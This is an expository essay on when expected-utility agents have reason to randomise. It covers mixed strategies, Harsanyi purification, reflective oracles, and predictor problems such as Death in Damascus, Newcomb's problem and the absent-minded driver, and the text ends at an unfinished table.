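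An agent can randomise and still satisfy the axioms. The traveller who tosses a coin between tied flights satisfies all of them. Even an agent that sometimes takes an option it likes less may have preferences that satisfy the axioms and fail to act on them, though this distinction is harder to draw if, like many economists, we define preferences as dispositions to choose. However, a strict preference for randomising conflicts with independence.

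Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes a "basic tension between stochastic choice and expected utility theory". The paper concerns a common rule in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The rule makes the probability of choosing an action with value Q proportional to exp(βQ), so any action could be chosen, but better actions are more likely. The number β controls how strongly the rule favours better actions.

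If β is 0.5 and the options are worth 10 and 6, as before, the rule selects A about 88 per cent of the time, for an average of 9.52. An agent with only A available would get 10, so adding B as an option makes the agent worse off under this rule.

Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of the choice (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are) divided by β. Here the bonus is 0.73, which raises the value of the random choice to 10.25. The agent now values choosing at random more than getting A for certain. Pitis accepts that this violates independence if the axiom covers the agent's own choices.

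Pitis's solution is to apply independence only to chance events outside the agent, and to treat the bonus as the value of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. The rule and the bonus then follow from further conditions. One of these, which Pitis calls a strong assumption, ties the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose if the action were removed from the menu. The argument shows that an agent could consistently value its choices this way, but it gives an agent that cares only about what it ends up with no reason to do so. Pitis describes whether an agent should value its own ability to choose as a design decision.

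Other writers treat the theorem as a ban on mixing. *[SEQ RERUN] Lawful Uncertainty*, which introduces a repeat of Yudkowsky's post, summarises the post's lesson for random situations as "really not to behave randomly". That is good advice for the cards, where blue is strictly better, but it doesn't apply to ties. Icard, who elsewhere states the result exactly, also refers to a "Bayesian prohibition on randomization".

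In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky compares a proof that randomising improves an algorithm to a machine that supposedly extracts work from a heat bath. He quotes a commenter who points out that an average over options never exceeds the best one. This shows that an agent never needs to randomise, but not that randomising is a mistake, because the options may all be equally good. The commenter made an exception for environments that respond to the form of the agent's rule as well as to the actions it produces.

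### When a toss is exactly a mixture

The results about mixtures apply to a coin toss only if the toss gives the agent the lottery pA + (1−p)B, where A and B are the lotteries it would get by choosing those options outright. The coin must carry no information about the outcomes, as in Zollman's account of mixed strategies. There are three further conditions:

- Nobody responds to the probabilities themselves.
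- The agent makes the draw once, or remembers the result.
- The outcomes, as described, include everything the agent cares about.

*Making decisions* has an example in which someone does respond. A police dispatcher can send a patrol to one of two places and wants to catch a gang that is about to strike one of them. Catching the gang is worth 1 and missing it 0. The gang listens to the police radio and will strike wherever the patrol isn't going, so ordering the patrol to either place is worth 0. If the dispatcher orders the patrol to toss a fair coin on the way, the gang can only guess, and the order is worth 0.5. This order is not a mixture of the other two, because such a mixture would be worth 0. As the notes point out, the dispatcher is still maximising expected utility, by giving the best of three possible orders.

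Memory affects what an agent can achieve by tossing a coin. If a driver who can't tell whether she has already passed a junction tosses a coin at each one, she may go straight on at one and turn at the next, which she could never do by always turning or always going straight. If she instead settles what she does at every junction with a single toss before she leaves home, she only ends up with one of those two plans.

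The description of the outcomes matters if the traveller enjoys the suspense of not knowing which flight she will get. Suppose the suspense is worth 0.1, so a toss between two flights worth 0.8 each is worth 0.9. If we describe the outcomes only as flights, she seems to prefer a mixture to both of its options. If we include the suspense, the toss leads to outcomes that she couldn't get by booking either flight without a toss, so it is not a mixture of the original options.

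The usual conclusion is that some unmixed option is at least as good as the toss. Even when the toss is an exact mixture, this holds in full only if the agent has a single probability distribution and a complete ranking. An agent that has a range of probabilities for the horse race and ranks bets by their lowest expected utility may prefer the toss between the Red and Blue tickets to either ticket. An agent that can't compare two options may also be unable to compare the toss with either of them.

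Some limits on randomising remain even without a complete ranking. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) proves one for agents that judge actions by several utility functions. Here, one action beats another if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. If a random policy gives a beaten action any probability, the agent can improve the policy by moving that probability to the action that beats it.

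## Why do expected utility players use mixed strategies in games?

Game theorists treat mixed strategies as ordinary play, yet they usually assume that players maximise expected utility. Both ideas owe much to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which set out a theory of games in which players randomise, along with utility axioms implying that randomising between options is never better than choosing the best one.

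### What the axioms were for

Émile Borel studied mixed strategies in the early 1920s, and von Neumann proved his main theorem about them in 1928, well before *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) took up utility. The book calls its standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic". Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to study games, so they assumed that every participant is after money, or some other single good that people can freely divide and transfer, and that amounts of it measure satisfaction.

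The axioms justified part of this shortcut, the treatment of utility as a number. Many economists at the time thought that only the order of a person's preferences had meaning. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, few of them still supported expected utility theory by the early 1940s. With the axioms, economists could answer this doubt by deriving the numbers from a person's ranking of gambles. A theory of mixed strategies needs such numbers because it compares strategies by their average payoffs.

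Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, such as how often a coin lands heads, rather than degrees of belief. A stranger's single move in a game has no long-run frequency, so the axioms in this form don't specify how a player should weigh what a particular opponent might do.

Giocoli (2006) argues in *Do prudent agents play lotteries?* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's book contains no decision theory, and that "rational behavior" meant only one thing to von Neumann, following the minimax criterion, which means choosing the strategy with the best worst case. In *John von Neumann's Panmathematical View*, Giocoli (2010) describes von Neumann's aim as a theory of strategy that makes no reference to what the players expect of each other. If this is right, von Neumann never meant the axioms to explain why players use mixed strategies. But the axioms apply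 to anyone who satisfies them, whatever their intended purpose, so we still need to check that the two parts of the book agree.

### A game with no stable pair of actions

Two players each choose H or T without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what the row player wins, in utility. The column player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
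| **Row plays H** | 2 | 0 |
| **Row plays T** | 0 | 1 |

Whichever actions the players choose, one of them will want to switch. If both play H, the column player would rather play T. The row player would then switch to T, the column player would go back to H, and the row player would do the same.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if we allow mixed strategies.

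To find the equilibrium here, suppose the column player plays H with probability q. The row player then earns 2q on average from H and 1−q from T, and both equal 2/3 when q is 1/3. Now suppose the row player plays H with probability p. The column player then loses 2p on average from H and 1−p from T, and these are equal when p is 1/3. If each plays H a third of the time, neither can gain by changing.

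Mixing in these proportions also gives each player a guarantee. If the row player chooses either action outright, she could get nothing. If she plays H with probability 1/3, she averages 2/3 whatever the column player does. He can likewise keep his average loss down to 2/3 by mixing, but could lose 1 or more if he chooses an action outright.

Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee herself equals the least that the other can hold her to. This amount is called the value of the game. Karlin and Peres explain in *Game Theory, Alive* (2015) that these guarantees hold even if each player knows the other's strategy, which in this game means knowing the probability of H but not how the coin will land.

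This is consistent with the result about mixtures. When q is 1/3, the row player earns 2/3 from H, from T and from any mixture of them. In every mixed equilibrium, each action that a player might take must be a best reply to the other players' strategies, because otherwise she could do better by moving its probability to a better action. A player who mixes in equilibrium is therefore randomising between options with equal expected utility, which expected utility theory permits but does not require.

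A small change in belief breaks the tie. If the row player thinks the column player will play H with probability 0.4, then H is worth 0.8 to her and T is worth 0.6. A mixture that gives H probability p is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, so she should play H outright. The equilibrium mixture is still worth 2/3, about 0.13 less than H.

### The puzzle of the proportions

In equilibrium, the row player plays H only a third of the time, even though she wins twice as much when they match on H as when they match on T. If the prize for matching on H rose from 2 to 3, she would play H only a quarter of the time, because her probabilities have to keep the column player indifferent between H and T, and he would now have more to lose by playing H.

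But she has no interest in keeping him indifferent. If she is confident that he will play H a third of the time, she can play H every time and still average 2/3. If he foresees this, he will play T every time, and they will no longer be in equilibrium. The equilibrium seems to require both players to randomise in exact proportions that neither has any reason to choose.

### Private reasons that look like chance

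In 1973 John Harsanyi proposed a solution, now called purification, in which no player randomises. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next for reasons only that player knows, such as her mood.

Suppose the row player gets a small bonus for playing H, equal to 0.1 times a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, which only she sees. The column player gets the same kind of bonus for playing H, based on a separate number that only he sees. In equilibrium, she plays H when her number is above about 0.31, and he plays H when his is above about 0.35. He therefore expects her to play H about 34.5 per cent of the time, and she expects him to play it about 32.3 per cent of the time.

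When he plays H 32.3 per cent of the time, H is worth 0.646 plus the bonus to her, and T is worth 0.677. She therefore prefers H exactly when the bonus is more than 0.031, which means her number is above 0.31. Unless her number is exactly at that threshold, she has one best action and takes it.

If the bonuses are ten times smaller, the frequencies become 33.4 and 33.2 per cent, and they approach one third as the bonuses shrink towards zero. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like these.

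Purification explains how players who never randomise could produce the equilibrium frequencies, but not how the row player comes to expect 32.3 per cent. If she expects 40 per cent, H is better than T by 0.2 before the bonus, and since the bonus is never lower than −0.1, she would play H whatever her mood.

### Mixtures as beliefs

A mixed strategy can also describe what the other players believe. On this view, each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about which one. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) contrasts this view with deliberate randomising.

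Robert Aumann, who doubted that serious people make important decisions by tossing coins, developed this view with Adam Brandenburger in 1995. They asked what players must know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other believes about her own action.

Suppose the column player thinks the row player is equally likely to play H and T. He expects to lose 1 by playing H and ½ by playing T, so he will play T. She knows his belief and that he is rational, so she is certain that he will play T, and she will play T too. But he knows that she is certain of this and that she is rational, so he can't think she is equally likely to play H and T. The same reasoning excludes every belief except that she plays H with probability 1/3.

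With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger needed stronger assumptions. The players' beliefs must come from a common prior, and everyone must know those beliefs, know that everyone knows them, and so on.

This explains the proportions without requiring anyone to randomise in them. The row player can simply play H, as long as the column player assigns it probability 1/3. But the equilibrium then no longer predicts what either player will do. This explanation also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other believes about them, which is a lot to assume even when they know each other well.

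The probabilities in a mixed strategy can also describe a population. If a third of all row players always play H and the rest always play T, a column player who meets one of them at random faces the same odds as against a single player who plays H with probability one third. But each row player is again indifferent between H and T, so her own payoffs don't keep the share of H players at exactly one third.

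### Safety against a shrewder opponent

Sometimes people have a reason to prefer tossing a coin to choosing for themselves. In Icard's example, a goalkeeper faces a penalty kicker who went right the last three times, so the goalkeeper expects right again. But the kicker may have foreseen this and switched to left, and the goalkeeper may foresee that too. If one of them is better at this kind of reasoning, the other may be safer letting a coin decide. Icard quotes a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa, who thought the virtue of mixed strategies was that they protect us from our own "human frailty".

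In the game above, a row player who plays H with probability 1/3 averages 2/3 whatever her opponent does. If he always plays H, she still averages only 2/3, although she could have won 2 every time.

An expected utility agent will give something up for the protection of a coin toss only if she thinks her opponent might outguess her. If she does, what he plays depends on how she chooses, so the toss is no longer a mixture of her two actions in the sense the theorem requires. If she doesn't but wants the guarantee for its own sake, she is ranking her options by their worst case instead of their expected utility.

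Outside zero-sum games, the equilibrium proportions may not be the safest ones. Suppose the row player's payoffs stay the same, but the column player now gets 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match. She then has to play H half the time to keep him indifferent. He still plays H a third of the time, so she still averages 2/3 in equilibrium.

However, her even mixture guarantees her an average of only ½, because he might always play T. If she plays H a third of the time, as before, she is guaranteed 2/3. A cautious player would therefore reject the equilibrium mixture for this one, which is worth just as much in equilibrium and carries no risk of a lower average.

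### Kadane and Larkey's objection

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a Bayesian player needs no special rules for games. She needs only a probability for each thing her opponent might do. Her opinions about what he expects of her, or what he thinks she expects of him, matter only through their effect on these probabilities. Equilibrium strategies are relevant only if they help her predict how he will play.

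Icard has a similar view. He accepts that knowing an opponent's interests may help a player choose her probabilities, but he doesn't think this makes the decision different in kind from one about the weather.

Harsanyi replied that Kadane and Larkey were discarding essential information. In many games, the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, and this limits what they can reasonably believe. Harsanyi considered working out those limits the most interesting problem in game theory.

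Suppose the row player in the 2/3 game thinks her opponent will play H with probability 0.4. Kadane and Larkey would tell her to play H. Harsanyi would ask how she arrived at 0.4, because a rational opponent who knew about it would expect her to play H and would certainly play T.

If she has seen this opponent choose H in 40 per cent of many earlier rounds, Kadane and Larkey have the better answer, because expected utility theory gives her no reason to ignore what she has seen. Harsanyi's argument is stronger when all she knows about her opponent is that he is as capable as she is. Even then, it supports only the belief that he will play H with probability 1/3, and she can hold that belief and still play H every time.

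### Programs that reason about each other

Harsanyi's players have to form accurate beliefs about each other, but what each one does depends on what the other believes. If two computer programs try to form such beliefs by running copies of each other, neither will ever finish.

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a solution that uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. If that other program always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above the threshold and no when it is below. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

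The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

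The 2/3 game works in the same way. The row player's program asks whether the column player's program will play H with a probability above 1/3, and plays H if the answer is yes and T if it is no. The column player's program asks the same question about the row player's, but plays T if the answer is yes and H if it is no.

Suppose the oracle always answers yes to the row player. She plays H, so the correct answer to the column player is yes, and he plays T, which makes the oracle's answer to her wrong. If the oracle always answers no to her, she plays T, he plays H, and its answer to her is wrong again. The oracle must therefore answer her at random, which it may do only if he plays H with probability exactly 1/3. He plays H with that probability only if the oracle answers him at random too, so she must also play H with probability exactly 1/3.

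Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that expected utility agents who consult a reflective oracle about each other play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent asks the oracle which action is better and takes it, without choosing to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the actions are equally good. The resulting probabilities form an equilibrium because the oracle's answers would otherwise be incorrect.

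This shows that it is logically possible for expected utility agents to predict each other accurately, given an oracle that no computer program could replace. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can at least produce a series of approximations that converge on a reflective oracle's answers.

### Players who violate independence

All these accounts assume that a player is indifferent to mixing between equally good actions. This follows from betweenness if we extend that condition to ties. Without the extended condition, she may like or dislike such mixing.

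Phade and Anantharam study players who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model that psychologists developed to describe how people actually choose. It replaces the probabilities in the expected utility formula with decision weights, which can give a small chance of a large prize more weight than its probability. They prove that such a player satisfies betweenness only if she is an expected utility agent.

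One of their examples, Charlie, dislikes mixing. He can choose between a gamble with an even chance of about $4.60 or nothing and a gamble with an even chance of about $3.30 or $1. He values each gamble at 2, but a fair coin toss between them at only 1.985.

Suppose the row player in the 2/3 game has this kind of aversion. For any mixture, she likes one of her two actions better, so she never mixes. If she plays H, the column player's best reply is T, and she would rather have played T. If she plays T, his best reply is H, and she would rather have played H. So the game now has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

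In 1990 Vincent Crawford showed that Nash equilibrium can fail in this way when players dislike mixing, and he proposed using an equilibrium in beliefs instead. The row player then takes a single action. The column player thinks there is a 1/3 chance that it is H, and this belief makes H and T equally good for her. Neither player has to mix, so her dislike of mixing does no harm.

Players who don't maximise expected utility may want to mix. In an example from Phade and Anantharam, Alice chooses between a 34 per cent chance of $20,000 and a 17 per cent chance of $30,000. She prefers the first gamble, which scores about 969 in the model, to the second, which scores about 932.

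She is also offered a draw that gives her the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17. Overall, the draw gives her a 32 per cent chance of $20,000 and a 1 per cent chance of $30,000. She gives the 1 per cent chance a weight of about 8 per cent, so the draw scores over 1,000 and she prefers it to both gambles.

Alice can't simply toss a coin, though. If it selected the $30,000 gamble, she would switch to the other one, which she prefers. She needs a trusted person or a machine to make the draw and carry out the result without asking her again. Phade and Anantharam call this a black-box strategy. It leads them to distinguish four kinds of equilibrium for players who follow cumulative prospect theory:

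| Equilibrium | What each player chooses | What the others believe | Does every finite game have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | An action | They know the action | No |
| Mixed | An action | They assign probabilities to the actions | Yes |
| Black-box | A black-box strategy | They know the strategy | No |
| Mixed black-box | A black-box strategy | They assign probabilities to the possible strategies | Yes |

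An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only if players can be uncertain about what the others have chosen. Allowing players to randomise is not enough, because a player who dislikes mixing won't do it. For expected utility players, mixed, black-box and mixed black-box equilibria are equivalent, so it doesn't matter whether the probabilities describe how a player randomises or what her opponent believes she has chosen.

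## Does randomising help against someone who can predict the agent?

In the 2/3 game's mixed equilibrium, the row player does no better by randomising than by choosing H or T outright. This changes if the column player can find out how she chooses before he moves.

### When the opponent learns the probabilities

Suppose the column player learns the probability p with which she will play H, but not how her coin will land. He expects to lose 2p if he plays H and 1−p if he plays T. He picks whichever is smaller, so she earns the smaller of 2p and 1−p:

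| Probability of H | Her average if he plays H | Her average if he plays T | What she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

She earns nothing from either pure choice, but 2/3 from randomising with p = 1/3. She would therefore pay any price below 2/3 to use a suitable coin, even though she is an expected utility agent.

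Like the police dispatcher's order to toss a coin, this is consistent with the theorem, because each value of p is a separate option and she takes the best one. Each pure commitment gives her 0 for certain, and so would any mixture of the two. Committing to p = 1/3 instead gives her a 1/3 chance of winning 2 if he replies with H, or a 2/3 chance of winning 1 if he replies with T.

If the column player could see the coin land before he moved, she would face a true mixture. He would play T whenever the coin selected H and H whenever it selected T, so she would always get 0. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing, but one who can predict the robot's random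 number generator wins every round.

When Icard asks whether randomising can be rational, he sets aside cases where an adversary sees the agent's probabilities and then moves. In those cases the agent's choice causes the adversary's move, so Icard thinks it is trivial that randomising can help.

The effect also occurs in games where one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000 for an investment, and a robot will act for him. If Alice lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000. If the robot defects, Bob takes her $100,000. If Alice refuses to lend, neither gets anything.

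Suppose Alice can inspect the robot's probabilities for free. A robot that always cooperates earns Bob $20,000, and one that always defects earns him nothing, because Alice walks out. But if the robot cooperates with probability 5/6, Alice breaks even on average by lending. If she does lend, Bob averages about $33,300, more than either deterministic robot earns him.

This advantage disappears if inspecting the robot costs Alice even a little. Bob would always use a robot that left her with no profit on average, so she could never recover the cost. She therefore wouldn't inspect, which would give Bob a strong incentive to submit a robot that defects, so she would walk out. If she could predict the robot's actual action, there would be an equilibrium in which both made a profit. Bob's access to an unpredictable coin thus leaves both of them worse off.

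The result changes again if Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms. In one version, she prefers those terms if the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time. Bob earns more when she lends on the original terms, so he has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation from falling below that level. Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which Alice and Bob both profit, provided that inspection is cheap enough.

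### Death in Damascus

A predictor may also know an agent well enough to guess her choice without observing it. The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether she will stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and will wait in the city he predicted. If she is in the other city, she survives.

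Suppose survival is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, and Death correctly predicts 99 per cent of deliberate choices but can't predict a fair coin. Should she let a coin choose the city?

Two versions of expected utility theory give different answers because they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so going is worth 0.01, and so is staying in Damascus. Tossing the coin is worth 0.5, because it has an even chance of sending her to the city where Death isn't.

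Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. Death has already chosen his city, and nothing the traveller does now can move him. Let q be her present probability that he is in Damascus. This probability stays the same whichever act she considers:

| Option | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0.01 | 1−q |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.01 | q |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | ½q + ½(1−q) = 0.5 |

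As with the tickets on the two horses, Red and Blue, the coin's causal value never exceeds the larger of q and 1−q.

Both calculations are consistent with the result about mixtures. On the causal calculation, the coin is a mixture of going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus. On the evidential calculation, it is not, because any mixture of the two would give the traveller a 1 per cent chance of survival, as each city does, and the coin gives her 50 per cent.

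The theories therefore assign different lotteries to her choice of a city. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't settle which assignment is right, because it ranks lotteries but doesn't match them to acts. Savage's theorem doesn't settle it either. As Icard notes, Savage assumes that an agent's choice gives it no evidence about the state of the world, which rules out Death's prediction.

### Should the traveller pay for the coin?

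In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed turned this disagreement into an argument against causal decision theory by adding a small fee for the coin. In "On Dicing with Death" (2018), Lu reproduces the calculation and defends causal decision theory against his argument.

Survival is now worth 10. On the causal calculation, going to Aleppo is worth 10q, staying in Damascus is worth 10(1−q), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which is more than the coin is worth. Causal decision theory therefore rules out buying the coin, whatever the traveller thinks about Death's location. Ahmed thinks buying it is the only rational choice, so he concludes the theory is false.

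This argument depends on the fee. If the coin were free and q were ½, all three options would be worth 5 and causal decision theory would permit a toss. With the fee, the coin is worse than at least one of the cities at every value of q. But an evidential decision theorist would pay any fee below 4.9, because choosing a city deliberately is worth only 0.1.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would refuse to pay for the coin. If a thousand travellers bought it, about 500 would survive, compared with about ten if they chose a city themselves.

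Causalists can accept these figures. They reply that a traveller who stays in Damascus and dies there would have lived if she had gone to Aleppo, whereas buying the coin would have given her only a half chance of surviving. The figures compare people for whom Death is in different places, and the traveller can't change where Death is. But she knows in advance that whichever city she chooses, the other would probably have saved her, so this reasoning doesn't help her avoid the mistake.

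### Deliberation that settles at one half

The causal calculation depends on q, which the story doesn't specify. Since Death predicts well, q should depend on what the traveller expects herself to do. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay in Damascus and certain that she won't buy the coin. Then

q = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892

Aleppo is now the better choice. But as she becomes more inclined to go there, she should become more confident that Death is there too. If she were certain to go to Aleppo, q would be only 0.01 and staying would look better.

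Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation that applies to such cases. The agent evaluates her options, becomes somewhat more inclined towards the better ones, revises her probabilities and evaluates the options again. For the traveller, this process settles when she is equally inclined towards the two cities and q is ½. The cities are then equally good, and the coin is worse than either by the amount of the fee, so she gives no probability to choosing it.

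James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius have used this model to defend causal decision theory, but causalists disagree about what the traveller should do when her deliberation settles. Harper thought she should choose each city with probability ½, becoming a chance device herself. Joyce allows her to pick either city or toss a coin of any bias. According to Soares and Levinstein, Arntzenius thinks the theory tells her only what to believe about her choice. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the version in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision often relies on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively defends Joyce's proposal.

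If Harper is right, the traveller has a reason not to buy the coin. Lu points out that she can randomise for free, in her head or by tossing one of the coins she would have used to pay the fee. But this helps her only if Death can't predict the result. Soares and Levinstein assume that he can predict any mental coin toss, so she will still meet him if she randomises in her head.

*Dicing with death*, a blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, separates the possibilities. Something has to break the tie when the traveller's deliberation leaves her undecided, and Death may or may not be able to predict it. The same is true of the coin she can buy. If survival is worth 10 and Death is always right about deliberate choices, the average results seem to be:

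| | Death can't predict the tie-break | Death can predict the tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| **Death can't predict the coin** | Causal: 5. Evidential: 5 minus the fee | Causal: 0. Evidential: 5 minus the fee |
| **Death can predict the coin** | Causal: 5. Evidential: 0 | Causal: 0. Evidential: 0 |

Causal decision theory does better whenever Death can't predict how the undecided traveller will break a tie, because she then gets the benefit of randomising without paying for it. Ahmed's argument depends on the case in the top right of the table, where Death can predict how she will break a tie but not how the coin will land.

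The post argues that even there, causal decision theory doesn't recommend remaining undecided. If Death can predict how she will break the tie, she always ends up in the city where he is waiting. Her tie-break is like a coin that carries information about the outcomes, except that it leads her to the worse one. Leaving the choice to it is therefore worth 0 even on the causal calculation, and buying the fair coin would be better.

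But she can't settle on the coin either. If she is certain that she will buy it, she should think Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going straight to Aleppo then seems to give her the same chance of survival without the fee. On this account, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. The post suggests that decision theory may offer no guidance here, or may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. Deciding to toss the coin is the best of these states by one measure the post considers.

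The post also describes a version in which the fee is the loss of both arms. If the traveller expects to pay it, she seems to have a good reason to keep her arms and simply go to Aleppo. This makes the causalist's refusal more appealing, but refusing wouldn't make her safe, because Death would probably have predicted that change of mind too.

### Is the story misleading?

Lu instead doubts that Death could predict the traveller's choice at all. Records of her past behaviour would be a poor guide to such an unusual decision. If Death simulated her reasoning, the simulation would end up as undecided as she is and wouldn't reveal which city she would pick.

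This reply is weaker than it looks, because Death could simulate both her reasons and whatever breaks the tie in her brain. The argument also doesn't require Death to be extraordinarily accurate. If Death were right about deliberate choices only 60 per cent of the time, each city would have an evidential value of 4 and the coin would be worth 5 minus the fee. An evidential decision theorist would still pay any fee below 1, and a causal decision theorist would still pay nothing.

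Lu's second point is about our intuitions. In one of his examples, a footballer faces a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of penalties by watching how the kicker moves. The footballer has a gadget that can randomise the direction of the kick at the last moment, but using it leaves a small scar on his hand. He should use it, and causal decision theory also implies this, because the gadget prevents the goalkeeper from reading his movements.

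In the other example, the goalkeeper makes his prediction as soon as the footballer steps onto the pitch, then keeps his eyes closed until he dives, and he is just as successful. Lu thinks that using the gadget would now do nothing but leave a scar. He suspects that people want to buy the coin in Damascus because they imagine the goalkeeper who is still watching, when Death is more like the one with his eyes closed.

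People may well confuse the two cases, but someone who understands the difference could still use the gadget. A spectator who wanted to bet on a goal would much rather bet on a kicker who used it, even against the second goalkeeper. The dispute is over whether that gives the kicker a reason to use the gadget. Lu says it doesn't. He accepts that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death can predict them and they have no other way to randomise, but he blames their situation rather than the theory.

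Soares and Levinstein think the traveller should buy the coin, but they also reject evidential decision theory. In one of their examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have caused $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Paying would be good evidence that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, even though the payment does nothing to protect the house.

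Soares and Levinstein propose functional decision theory, on which an agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer. Death's prediction depends on the traveller's procedure, so if it selected Aleppo, he would be in Aleppo. The termites don't depend on the homeowner's procedure. On this theory, therefore, the traveller should buy the coin and the homeowner should keep her money. The theory's main difficulty, which Soares and Levinstein acknowledge, is that nobody has a full account of what would be true if a fixed procedure gave an answer that it doesn't give. They also allow that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend buying the coin.

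*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* applies Skyrms's model to Death in Damascus and concludes that unstable choices are no problem for causal decision theory. But Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls the right causalist response to such choices an open problem.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money in expectation, and extends it to a Dutch book over several choices. But Weatherson describes a game with a coin and a skilled predictor in which evidential decision theory foreseeably does worse than some prominent versions of causal decision theory. So a poor result in one example is not enough to decide between the theories.

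### Predictors that penalise randomising

Some predictors make randomising worse than either pure choice. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty if he predicted that the agent would take both. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves it empty if he expects the agent to choose at random.

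The effect of this stipulation is clearest if we compare it with other rules a predictor might follow. Suppose the agent's utility equals the amount of money received, the predictor makes no mistakes, and the agent considers a coin that selects the closed box alone with probability 0.51. On the evidential calculation, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. The value of the coin depends on the predictor's rule:

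| When the predictor fills the closed box | Evidential value of the coin |
|---|---|
| The agent is more likely than not to take only that box | $1,000,490 |
| He foresees that the coin will select only that box | $510,490 |
| He foresees that the agent will take only that box without randomising | $490 |

Under the first rule, the coin is better than both pure choices, because the agent is sure to get the $1,000,000 and has a 49 per cent chance of the extra $1,000. Under the second, the coin is a mixture of the two, with a 51 per cent chance of $1,000,000 and a 49 per cent chance of $1,000. Under Nozick's rule, the coin is worse than both, because the closed box is empty and the agent has only a 49 per cent chance of the $1,000.

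A causal decision theorist who must choose after the predictor has acted takes both boxes under all three rules. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Using the coin would lose her that $1,000 with probability 0.51, so she regards it as $510 worse than taking both.

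## Does randomising help an agent that forgets or is copied?

Randomising can also help an agent when nobody is trying to predict it, if it has to act more than once and can't tell the occasions apart.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning her trip home. She has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If she passes both exits, she will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and she knows that when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

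She can't plan to pass the first exit and leave at the second, because she would have to know which one she was at. Without a coin, she can only plan to leave at any exit she reaches, which is worth 0, or never to leave, which is worth 1.

Now let her toss a biased coin at each exit and continue with probability p. She gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so her expected utility is

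4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

| Probability of continuing | First exit | Home | Motel | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
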